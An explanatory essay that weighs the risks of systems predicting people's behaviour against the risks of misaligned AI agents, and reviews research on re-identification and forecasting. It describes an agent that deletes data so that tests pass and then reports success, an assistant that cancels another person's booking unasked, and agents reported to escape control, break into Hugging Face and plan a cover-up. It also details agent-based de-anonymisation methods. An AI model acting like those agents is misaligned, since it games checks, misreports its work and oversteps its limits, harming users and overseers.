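# Comparing Catastrophic Risks from Systems That Predict People's Behaviour with Risks from Misaligned AI Agents

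## The two kinds of AI system and the dispute over which is more dangerous

People who study how AI could cause harm on a very large scale disagree about which of several risks deserves the most worry. Some critics point to software that predicts what people will do from records of their past behaviour, since firms and states can use the predictions to gain power over whole populations. Others point to AI systems that act on their own and may pursue goals nobody intended. The two groups are worried about different kinds of system, which go wrong in different ways.

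### A score that ranks residents

Suppose a city's police want to know which residents are likely to join a protest next month. The city already holds *behavioural data* about them, meaning records of what people do, such as purchases, movements, searches, messages and contacts. Engineers run a training program on records from past years, for which they know who protested. The program gives each entry in a record a weight, with a call to a known organiser getting more than a train ticket to the capital. It uses the weights to calculate a score for every past resident, compares the scores with what those residents did, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The engineers then feed in this year's records and get an estimate for each resident of P(protest | x), the probability that someone with record x will protest. One resident gets 0.04 and another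 0.61.

The software only produces the scores. An officer sorts the list, chooses a cutoff score and decides what to do about the people above it, such as visiting them, calling their employers or banning them from train travel. This kind of software is a *predictive system*, which learns patterns from data and outputs a score or forecast about a person or group for someone else to act on.

In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI and surveillance capitalism are undermining democracy*, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian points out that a prediction of this sort places a person in a class whose members behave in a certain way on average. The resident with 0.61 may be nothing like the others in her class. In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about her book on prediction, the philosopher Carissa Véliz explains that the method also relies on the future resembling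 the past, because all data are historical.

Chinese police already use systems close to the imagined one. In June 2022 The New York Times described software that collects data on petitioners, people who try to take complaints about local officials to higher authorities, and scores them on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. A procurement document included plans to train machine-learning models on the data later, according to the passage quoted in Mind Matters (2022). This suggests that the early scores came from simpler rules. The China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a system in Guizhou province that rates how dangerous a person is, using criminal and drug records, serious mental illness and tense family relationships. A law university in Chongqing has built another for petitioners only. Predictive policing in China draws on texts, calls,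 payments, flights, video, DNA swabs, mail deliveries, and even water and power use, according to an Associated Press investigation published in Fortune (2025). Police can use the results to detain people for crimes they have not committed.

Some of these forecasts are about crowds rather than individuals. AsiaNews (2026) reported that an academy under the Fujian provincial government had filed a patent for software that would combine acoustic sensors, cameras and official reports to spot "potential mass incidents", the bureaucratic term for protests, strikes and riots. Patents and procurement papers are good evidence of what officials want, but weak evidence that the software works.

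### An agent that takes a shortcut

Now suppose a company wants to move its billing software to a new database and have every automatic test pass at the end, a job that would take a programmer two days. It gives the job to an *AI agent*, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by planning and acting through tools, with little human direction. At the agent's core is a language model, which its developers trained first on a large amount of text and then on practice tasks, rewarding it when the outcome scored well. The model turns the goal into a plan and issues a command, such as opening a file or running the tests. The computer carries out the command and returns the result as new text, which the model uses to choose its next step. This loop may run hundreds of times with nobody watching.

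On the second day, four tests still fail because some old customer records do not fit the new format. The agent deletes those records. Every test now passes and the agent reports success, but the company has lost data it needed.

The billing job is invented, but a similar, smaller case happened in Australia. A user asked an AI assistant to get a place in a popular gym class. The Indian Express' *‘We need to slow down’* (2026) reports that the assistant found a flaw in the gym's booking software and cancelled another member's place to move its user up the waiting list. The user had not told it to cancel anything.

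Such systems are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals, or use means, that their developers and users did not intend. The gym assistant had the right goal but used a means its user had not asked for. Training can cause misalignment even when developers are careful and well-intentioned. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways this can happen. The reward signal usually fails to capture everything the developers want, so a system may learn to meet the literal requirements of the task without doing what they intended. Training data also never cover every case, so a system that behaved well in training may pursue undesirable goals in an unfamiliar situation.

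### Who intends the harm

In the protest example, the officer intends the harm. He wants to keep people off the streets and uses the scores to choose his targets. In the billing example, possibly nobody intends the harm, since the company wanted its records kept and the developer wanted a satisfied customer. The data loss is equally harmful whether or not the agent itself can be said to "intend" anything, which is a philosophical question.

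*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorts the dangers by cause. It lists surveillance and censorship under malicious use, which it describes as having an intentional cause, and loss of control over AI systems under "rogue AIs", which it describes as having an internal one. Its other two categories are competitive pressure and accidents inside organisations, either of which could worsen surveillance and censorship as well as loss of control.

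The distinction between intended and unintended harm has exceptions for both kinds of system. Amazon once tried a hiring algorithm that marked down applicants whose CVs suggested they were women, because most of the company's successful candidates over the previous ten years had been men. Véliz describes the case in Véliz and Green, and no one at Amazon need have wanted that result. Bengio and colleagues note that a malicious person could also deliberately build a harmful goal into an agent. The contrast is therefore roughly that a human usually intends the harm from predictive systems, while possibly nobody intends the harm from misaligned agents. This still affects how the harm can be prevented. If someone intends it, the remedy is to restrain that person, which is hard if they run the police and the courts. If no one intends it, it can happen even when everyone involved means well.

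A second complication is that agents make predictions too. Véliz calls AI "nothing other than a prediction machine" and counts language models, which predict the next word, among her examples. That fairly describes the machinery, but the two kinds of system differ in what happens to their output, although some products combine both. A predictive system's score goes to a person or an institution that acts on it, whereas an agent's output is already an action, such as a command that deletes a file.

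### What counts as a catastrophe

A *global catastrophe* is harm on a worldwide scale, such as many millions of deaths, from which humanity could still recover. The Black Death is a reasonable guide to the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues put its toll at 200 million, and the population eventually grew back. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, which can include unending oppression. Smaller harms, such as a deleted database or one wrongful arrest, are neither. Hendrycks and colleagues follow this standard usage, defining existential risks as catastrophes from which humanity could not recover. They name extinction as the most obvious example and also include the creation of a permanent dystopian society.

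Under the standard definition of "existential risk", a surveillance state could qualify even with everyone still alive, though many people take the term to mean only extinction. But a regime that watched and imprisoned its people for a century and then fell would have done terrible harm without causing an existential catastrophe, and a regime confined to one country would leave the rest of humanity its prospects. Anyone who argues that predictive systems pose an existential risk therefore has to show how oppression could become both worldwide and permanent. Those who fear agents don't have to argue for permanence, because extinction is permanent, but they must explain how software that deletes records or cancels gym places could come to kill everyone.

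### How the dispute developed

The literature on machines with the wrong goals is the older of the two. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out its warnings at book length in *Superintelligence* in 2014. As New Humanist's *He who fights monsters... and AI* summarises it, the argument rests mainly on two ideas. The first is that the goals of a very capable AI system may differ from ours. The second is that, whatever its goals are, the system will tend to seek more resources and remove obstacles, and humans could be both a resource and an obstacle. When Bostrom wrote, no existing systems resembled the ones he described, so the case rested on reasoning about what a capable goal-seeker would do.

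The worry about prediction grew out of how internet companies make money. In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, published in German in 2018 and in English in 2019, the Harvard professor Shoshana Zuboff argues that Google and later Facebook found they could turn behavioural data into "prediction products" and sell them to businesses that wanted to know, and in her view to shape, what people would do next. She blames a business model that was already making large profits.

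The two lines of thought came into open dispute in 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on AI later won a Nobel prize, left Google to speak about the dangers. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the main AI companies, then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement left out permanent oppression, the other half of the standard definition. Critics replied that talk of extinction distracted from harms that AI was already doing.

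AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, published a more developed version of that reply. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object that the debate treats superintelligence as inevitable, so that policy must adapt to it, when societies could still choose which systems they want. They add that this focus benefits AI companies, which can present themselves as responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for nearer harms. They also describe another route to collapse, in which human rights violations weaken democracies, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and the world then cannot deal with any existential threat. They consider this route about as plausible as the one through misaligned AI, but concede that their claim of a bias against such long causal chains still needs empirical research.

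Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2024 that present and emerging harms often share mechanisms and solutions, and that dealing with them is "not a question of either/or". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a similar position in January 2026. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) includes AI systems with misaligned goals and AI-enabled totalitarianism as separate items in its list of risks. Amodei thinks a powerful AI could draw up a complete list of everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who had never openly said so. Such a list would extend the protest score to a whole country and to private opinion.

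By the spring of 2026, public talk of extinction from AI had faded. Véliz's *Prophecy*, which came out in April, argued that prediction is the main ethical problem with AI and that people invoke the existential threat to win arguments. The discussion shifted in late July, when OpenAI reported that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part and had planned the break-in and a cover-up on message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents.

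On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the company, publicly agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026). In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition for a way to slow development, Ghaffary reports in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*. Coxon's and Hubinger's remarks are testimony about what insiders believe, while the summer's break-ins provide evidence of how agents behave. It would still take a long argument to show that agents capable of such break-ins could cause extinction.

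The replies came over the following month. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called existential risk a convenient subject for executives who would rather not discuss data centres and AI weapons. It may be convenient, but that has no bearing on whether the warnings are true, and Lennard sets aside the question of what the executives believe. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that the industry had been allowed to set the terms of the debate. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that the chief executives were the danger. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, was more afraid of people using AI to oppress and kill other people than of AI killing everyone.

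These critics are allies, but they make different claims. Some say that talk of extinction is a distraction, which is a claim about attention. Others argue that people with AI are more dangerous than AI itself, which covers drones and propaganda as well as surveillance. Only some agree with Véliz and Zuboff that the power to predict behaviour is itself the central danger, and that is the claim to compare with the fear of misaligned agents.

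### Three questions

The comparison depends on three questions: how likely each catastrophe is, how bad and lasting it would be, and what anyone can do about it. People can agree on one and disagree on another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that permanent worldwide oppression has a 10% chance and extinction by misaligned agents a 2% chance, and that both would be equally bad. Oppression is then the larger risk. But if a given budget could cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, or the chance of oppression from 10% to only 9.8%, it would do five times as much good spent on preventing extinction. Someone who thinks one outcome is far worse than the other may reach different conclusions from the same figures.

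The likelihood of each risk also depends on a different set of conditions. Misaligned agents would have to be capable of enormous damage and able to keep people from correcting them. Predictive systems would cause a catastrophe through human institutions. Their predictions would first have to be reasonably good, or at least good enough to be useful to someone who does not mind punishing the wrong people. The predictions would then have to give their owners real power over people, and that power would have to spread across the world and last.

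## How well behavioural data predicts what people will do

"Prediction" covers at least four tasks, and accuracy on one is a poor guide to accuracy on the others. Software is now good at identifying the person behind an anonymous record, at least if that person has left traces online. It is moderately good at guessing private traits, such as how someone votes, and poor at forecasting how one person's life will turn out, such as what they will be doing in three years. Forecasts of what people will do next, and how many of them will do it, range from very good to useless, depending mostly on how routine the behaviour is.

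### Putting a name to a record

Identifying someone takes little data, because every fact about a person rules out many other people. In a country of 50 million, 26 independent facts that are each true of half the population are enough to leave one person, since 2^26 is about 67 million. Most facts about behaviour are true of far less than half the population, so fewer are needed. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of ZIP code, date of birth and sex is unique for about 87% of Americans. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found in 2013 that knowing where someone was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of the 1.5 million people in a set of mobile phone records. In a newer dataset of 100,000 people in Japan, knowing where someone was at one time is enough to single out about 13% of them, and knowing it for two times is enough for about 97%, according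 to *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025).

To identify the person behind a unique but anonymous record, someone has to link it to a source that names them. For years this was slow, skilled work. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, for example, needed a purpose-built algorithm to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public profiles on the film site IMDb. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), general-purpose AI agents can now do similar matching from a plain-language instruction.

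The change is clearest for location data. In 2007 John Krumm used a program to guess where 172 drivers lived from their GPS traces, looked up the addresses in a free phone directory, and named about 5% of the drivers. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, recruited 43 people in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone location data around their real home and work addresses. Their AI agents inferred each person's home from where the phone was at night and their workplace from where it clustered on weekdays, then converted both to addresses. The agents checked the federal buildings register to see whether the home was a single-family house, and searched directories, company pages and social media for someone who matched. They gave 19 names, of which 18 were right. Each search cost $2.24 and took 17 minutes on average. The researchers had judged from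 their own web searches that only 25 of the 43 people were identifiable, so the agents found 72% of those 25.

People can also be identified from what they write. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had AI agents try to identify them. The agents correctly named 226 of them, which is a *recall* (the share of the people sought whom the system finds) of 67%. Their *precision* (the share of answers that are right) was 90%. Answering only when the evidence is strong usually raises precision but lowers recall, and guessing more freely does the opposite. With a separate method for linking Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, the researchers got 45.1% recall at 99% precision, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation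 of older techniques.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who once linked their forum account to their LinkedIn page were not trying very hard to hide. When they tried to match the accounts that the same people used in different film discussions on Reddit, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) found a similar gap between synthetic and real interviews. Wen and Li generated 822 synthetic interviews from the web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, and the best AI models named 47% to 48% of those people. In 1,250 real anonymised interviews, the researchers could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%. The true figure may be higher, because nobody outside the project that collected the interviews knows who the other people are. Still, most people with a small public footprint seem to remain hard to name from an interview alone.

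This protects them less than it might seem to, because the models' confidence ratings are a fairly good guide to whether their answers are correct. When Wen and Li kept only the answers that a model had marked as high-confidence, precision for the six strongest set-ups rose from 18–45% to 89–97%. An investigator who can skip the hard cases therefore gets a shorter list that is mostly correct. Forecasting is usually harder, because identification software only has to find an answer that already exists.

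### Guessing what people keep private

A private trait also exists already, but there may be no record of it, so the software has to infer it from things that tend to go with it. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested this with 3,511 Debate.org users who had declared themselves Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users whose side was clear from the partisan forums where they were popular. The researchers gave the language model GPT-4o only these users' posts on other topics, such as religion, health and music. It assigned roughly four in five of the Reddit users and a little over two in three of the Debate.org users to the right party, where random guessing would get half. Posts about religion or science revealed more about a user's party than posts about films. Some of the words that helped to identify a user's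 party, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift", are not political in themselves.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model may well do better. But the test was easier than real life in some respects. Everyone belonged to one of two equally sized sides, and the Reddit users were partisan enough to win approval in a party forum. A government looking for quiet dissenters among people who mostly do not care about politics would find the task harder.

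Personality is harder to infer than political party. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared people's scores on five standard traits, as judged by an AI system that chatted with them, with their scores on an ordinary questionnaire. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Squaring these correlations shows that the AI system's scores accounted for between 14% and 34% of the variation in the questionnaire scores.

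*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could use people's old Facebook posts to fill in a 60-question personality test as each person would. The study compared these answers with ones the models gave without any posts, and with answers drawn from the way people in general tend to score. Having the posts did not consistently help, and longer extracts did not reliably reduce the error. The models did best on people near the middle of each trait and often placed people with extreme scores near the middle too, which is a problem for anyone looking for unusual people, as police forces normally are. The models (GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma and Mistral) are old by now, so the result is better evidence that the task is difficult than that current models would fail at it.

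### Forecasting one person's life

In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades and material hardship. The teams had survey data going back to each child's birth, with 12,942 variables on 4,242 families. No team predicted any of the outcomes well, and the best entries only modestly beat a regression on four variables an expert had picked.

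Six outcomes are not many, and the organisers might have chosen six hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, therefore went back to the same survey and tried to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from what the survey had recorded up to age nine. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. Their measure was R², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average:

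R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of the squared errors from guessing the average)

R² is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model no better than guessing the average, and negative for a model that does worse. The median R² over the 484 outcomes was 0.03, so for a typical outcome the model's errors were only about 1.5% smaller than those from guessing the average for every family (the square root of 0.97 is 0.985). R² was zero or below for 31% of the outcomes.

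The most predictable outcome was whether the child's main caregiver was married to the other parent, with an R² of 0.63. Height came next at 0.62, and household income reached 0.53. These outcomes change slowly or can largely be inferred from earlier survey answers. Elaborate models added little even for these outcomes. A regression on the child's sex and height ranking at age nine predicted height nearly as well as the best of thousands of models. Across all outcomes, the median gain in R² from the full modelling procedure over a regression on one automatically chosen variable was 0.01.

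The obvious weakness of this evidence is the sample. Cantrell and colleagues have so far used data from 2,121 families, half of the total, and it is hard to tell patterns from coincidences when a model has thousands of variables and so few cases. Fifteen-year-olds may also be unusually hard to predict.

*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Dutch fertility challenge, a competition to predict which residents of the Netherlands aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to the end of 2020. Births suit this kind of test because they are easy to define and governments record almost all of them.

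In the first phase, 147 researchers in 41 teams worked with a long-running survey of people's health, values, relationships and plans. The outcome was known for only 1,382 people in the survey, and the organisers held back 395 of them for testing. In the second phase, 45 participants in 12 teams used the Dutch population registers, which cover family, income, education, jobs, benefits, housing and neighbourhoods for the whole country, in many cases back to the mid-1990s. The registers also show who is related to whom, so a team could check whether someone's sister had just had a baby. These teams trained their models on about four million people with the help of a national supercomputer, and the organisers tested the models on about a million others.

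The organisers scored the entries by *F1*, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best register model had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, so its F1 was 2 × 0.55 × 0.64 / 1.19, or 0.59. In a group of 1,000 residents, of whom about 150 will have a child, the model would pick out about 175 people. Of these, 96 would have a child and 79 would not, and the model would miss the other 54 people who have one. F1 is more useful than ordinary accuracy here because predicting "no child" for everybody would be right 85% of the time but have an F1 of zero.

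A simple regression on age, sex, partnership, education and existing children scored 0.19, much lower than the best models, so the registers do contain a lot of information. But the more advanced methods did no better than the winner, an ensemble of decision trees, which is a well-established technique. A language model trained further on life histories written out as text scored 0.57, as did a model built to learn from the order of events in people's lives. The five best models all missed the same 21% of parents, and combining models did not improve the predictions.

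The best survey model reached an F1 of 0.76, with 91% precision and 66% recall, after training on fewer than 1,000 people with known outcomes. Some of its lead over the register model arose because births were more common in the survey sample, and adjusting for that lowered its score to 0.63. On a shared group of people, though, the survey model still made smaller errors than the register model. Unlike the registers, the survey included people's own answers about whether and when they meant to have children. A regression on those answers alone scored 0.64. Asking people worked at least as well as using 25 years of official records on the entire population, which counts against the view that data can predict people's behaviour better than they can themselves. The result is less reassuring about protest, because few people would answer the police honestly about their plans, but some may tell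 their friends by text message.

Part of the remaining error comes from luck. Sivak and colleagues estimated this share by simulating a population in which only age, partnership and intentions matter, and everyone acts on a fixed plan. Chance still determines in which month a couple conceives, whether the pregnancy lasts, and whose contraception fails. A model given all three facts about everyone scores between 0.88 and 0.96 on the simulated version of the register data, and between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey version. The range comes mostly from uncertainty about how many births result from contraceptive failure. The researchers think the true ceiling is lower, since real people change their minds and lose partners. Even so, 0.59 is far below 0.88, so biological luck explains only part of the error. The rest must come from missing information, imperfect methods and other kinds of luck.

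Training on more people would probably not close this gap. When the researchers retrained the best register model on samples of different sizes, the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 cases. This suggests that a state surveilling its whole population would not improve its forecasts much by going from 100,000 records to millions. A new kind of information about each person could help. Adding the register model's forecasts to the survey model raised its F1 from 0.63 to 0.68 among people for whom both were available. Health records, genetic data and records of social contact were either missing from the competition or not allowed.

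Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) point out in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a low score in a prediction competition may be due to a small sample, badly measured variables or important facts that nobody recorded, so it doesn't show that lives are unpredictable in principle. They also list some better results. One study of people in their forties predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53, and school dropout is fairly predictable. A Danish model trained on labour and health records predicted deaths with an accuracy of about 78%. They conclude that, with the data typically available, predictions of individual lives will usually be better than chance but not very good.

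### The data that companies hold

Someone who thinks prediction is the central danger could reply that none of this tests the data that matter. Surveys and tax records contain little detail, while Google, Visa and the phone companies record, minute by minute, what people look at, where they go, what they buy and whom they write to. Cantrell and colleagues accept that results might differ for such data, and several recent studies come close to testing this properly.

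The densest data come from *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026), which recorded the phone screens of 20 people for a month. The recordings cover 1,800 hours of use and more than 360,000 actions, including any messages and searches that appeared on the screen. The researchers trained a model to predict what each person would do next, and used another language model to rate how well each predicted sequence matched the real one, from 0 to 1. About 17% of the predictions scored at least 0.5, as did 26% of those in which the model was highly confident. This is far better than chance, because a person might do thousands of things next on a phone, and the model clearly beat the alternatives. But most of its predictions were wrong, even with almost complete access to what people did on the device. A longer record does not necessarily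 help. *NextMe-800* (2026), which uses months of video from cameras that people wore, reports that the last few minutes are usually enough to predict a person's next small action, and that adding more history dilutes the evidence.

Payment data contain less detail about each person but cover many more people. *TREASURE* (Yeh, Saini et al., 2025) describes a model that Visa trained on about six billion transactions by 30 million cardholders. Its top prediction was right 14% of the time for the merchant where a cardholder would next spend money, 43% for the type of merchant, 19% for the city and 56% for the country. Fourteen per cent is impressive with many millions of possible merchants, and easily good enough to improve advertising, but it would be a weak basis for predicting where somebody will be tomorrow. Unlike the Dutch model, Visa's was still improving as the researchers added data,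 so its accuracy could rise further.

The same model did much better at detecting transactions that did not fit a cardholder's habits, outperforming Visa's existing system by 111% on an internal measure. This ability may be more relevant to surveillance, because a model of someone's routine can flag a departure from it without having predicted that departure.

Most people go to the same few places, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review of the field, gives a theoretical upper limit of about 93% for how predictable a person's location is. Adding data on where their friends go can bring real models close to that limit. The figure mostly reflects regular habits, although it is often taken as proof that behaviour in general is easy to predict. A forecast that a man will go home tonight is probably correct but of little use. A model that relies on his habits will probably miss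 the night he goes to his first demonstration instead.

Outsiders cannot check how good the best commercial systems are. The bank Revolut trained its model on 24 billion events from 26 million users, but *PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) gives only relative improvements because absolute figures are "commercially sensitive". Nubank uses a similar model in credit decisions for over 100 million people, and *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) likewise reports the gain in relative terms. According to *EventGPT* (2026), no large financial company has released such a model or tested one on public data. Revolut's results give one small clue. According to the summary in *CADENCE* (2026), Revolut's model was only modestly better than earlier methods at predicting whether a subscription payment would repeat the following month, and making the model a hundred times larger hardly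 changed this.

The reply is partly right. Companies predict some things well enough to make money and to decide who gets credit, and they may predict better than they admit. But where researchers have had rich behavioural data and published accuracy figures, they forecast the next purchase or the next tap on a screen, and most of those forecasts were wrong. Private messages are probably the most promising remaining source of data, because they could stand in for the question about intentions that improved the Dutch survey models so much. None of these studies tests whether messages can be used to predict what someone will do months later.

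### Choices in experiments, digital twins and groups

The most favourable result for predicting individual choices comes from psychology. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected the records of 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They converted the records to text and trained the language model Llama 3.1 further on them to produce a model called Centaur. In each experiment, they kept a tenth of the participants out of the training data and had Centaur predict each of those people's choices from what that person had done so far. In all but one of the experiments where the two could be compared, Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built. It also coped with changed instructions and with some types of task it had never seen.

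Binz and colleagues report an average log-likelihood for Centaur that amounts to giving a person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. This is a clear improvement for science, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one choice. The participants were also choosing from a short list of options in a game with fixed rules, unlike a person deciding whether to join a strike. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without explaining the thinking behind it. This matters somewhat even to a police force that only wants predictions, because a model that has only learned regularities has no particular reason to be right when circumstances change.

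Outside such games, rich personal data has helped much less than companies in the field had hoped. A *digital twin* here is a language model that has a large amount of information about one real person and answers questions in that person's place. Early tests were encouraging. Twins matched people's answers 85% to 88% as well as people matched their own when they took the same survey twice. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and compared their responses with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article or apply for a job.

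The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model with no information about the person, and 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts. The rest of the 500 answers therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though they raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.20. The twins seem to have relied largely on what people of a given age, party and income tend to say, which is the problem Venkatasubramanian raised about placing people in a class. Newer models do not seem to have solved it. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports 68% to 72% accuracy over 17 tasks with several recent models, but mostly correlations below 0.30 on individual questions, and answers that varied less than those of real people.

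Groups should be much easier to predict than individuals because individual luck cancels out. Suppose that each of 10,000 people has a 15% chance of having a child in the next three years and that we know nothing else about them. The expected number of parents is 1,500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.15 × 0.85), or about 36. A forecaster can be 95% confident that the total will be within about 5% of 1,500 without knowing who the parents will be. Cantrell and colleagues saw a mild version of this effect when they predicted scales that combine several survey answers, which had a median R² of 0.06, against 0.02 for the other outcomes.

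The calculation assumes that the 15% is correct and that people act independently. An estimate from twins can be wrong. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' average answer was off by about a third of a standard deviation, which made it roughly as informative as the average of ten real people. People also don't decide independently whether to protest. They join a march because others are joining, so one arrest or one video can change the total by a factor of ten. The Fujian academy wants to patent software that would spot "mass incidents" from sensors and reports. It may be useful for noticing a crowd that has started to form, but that is easier than predicting one a month ahead.

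### Why rare behaviour is hard to predict

Even a very accurate test can flag mostly the wrong people when the trait it tests for is rare. Suppose a country of 50 million people has 5,000 protest organisers, and its police have software that is far better than anything described above. It has 99% *sensitivity* (also called recall), meaning that it flags 99% of the organisers, and 99% *specificity*, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of everyone else. The software flags 4,950 organisers, along with 1% of the other 49,995,000 people, which is 499,950. Only about 1% of the roughly 505,000 people flagged are organisers.

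The reason is the *base rate*, which is how common something is in a population before any test or prediction is made. Here it is one in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a flagged person is an organiser:

P(organiser | flagged) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

The same test would be correct for about 95% of the people it flagged if the base rate were 15%, as it is for births in the Dutch registers. Organisers are much rarer, so the test would need a specificity of about 99.99% for half of the people it flagged to be organisers. The best register model in the Dutch challenge had a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 91%. A model that accurate, if used to look for organisers, would find 3,200 of them and flag about 4.5 million other people.

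This is a strong argument against claims that the police can pick out future troublemakers by computer, but the software could still help them narrow their search. A random resident has a one in 10,000 chance of being an organiser, while a flagged resident has about a one in 100 chance. Police could apply a second test to the 505,000 people flagged. If it were equally good and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 9,900 names would remain, half of them organisers. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because someone who resembles an organiser in their phone records probably also resembles one in their travel records. Informers and interrogations might provide more independent evidence, but they cost much more per person. A ruler who worries more about missing an organiser than about jailing the innocent might skip these further checks. Police can also help make a forecast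 come true by acting on it.

The base rate is much less of an obstacle after the event. After a march, police with location records from the phone network can list the phones that were in the square, rather than having to predict who will attend. If the records carry no names, a few more times and places will single out most of the owners, and agents like those of Thees and colleagues can look for the names at about two dollars a person. The evidence that a state can find out who has already done something is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it can predict who will.

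## How prediction becomes power over people

A prediction has no effect until someone acts on it or hears about it. An employer may use it to decide whom to hire, and a website may use it to choose what each visitor sees. A forecast can also change people's behaviour in a way that makes it come true. These routes to power need very different amounts of accuracy. Because an employer controls the job, even a hiring score that is barely better than guessing can keep someone out of work. In most experiments, personal data have helped change people's beliefs less than either advertisers or their critics tend to assume, although changing beliefs seems to require much better knowledge of each person.

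### Scores that decide who gets a job or a loan

Banks, employers and courts had power over people long before they had software, because they control things that people need. Software makes each decision cheaper and can lead many institutions to make the same decision. In Véliz and Green, Véliz describes a job applicant whom a screening algorithm rates as unemployable. Other employers use much the same algorithm, or one trained on much the same data, so they reject the applicant too. The applicant stays out of work, and the first company can claim that its score was right.

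The damage depends on how much employers' mistakes overlap. Suppose a good candidate applies to ten firms, and each firm's software wrongly rejects 30% of good candidates. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.3^10, or about six in a million. If all ten firms use the same software, the chance is 30%. Real employers fall somewhere in between. An auditor who checked one firm at a time would find the same error rate in both cases and miss the difference.

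Véliz also met a man who gets rejected whenever he applies through the normal channels, even though senior people in technology companies who know his work make him excellent offers. She suspects that the software handles his unusual CV badly. This is only one anecdote, and her explanation is a guess, but it illustrates that a score has less power over someone who can get around it.

### Forecasts that come true because someone made them

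Véliz's applicant is a case of *performative prediction*, a prediction that changes the behaviour it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on the subject and gives the example of a bank that rates a borrower as likely to default. The bank charges him a higher interest rate, and the larger repayments cause him to default. Similarly, if a hospital's model gives a patient a high chance of dying, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. But performativity is not harmful in itself, because a prediction can also lead people to prevent a bad outcome. When a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, for example, staff can arrange extra care that keeps her at home.

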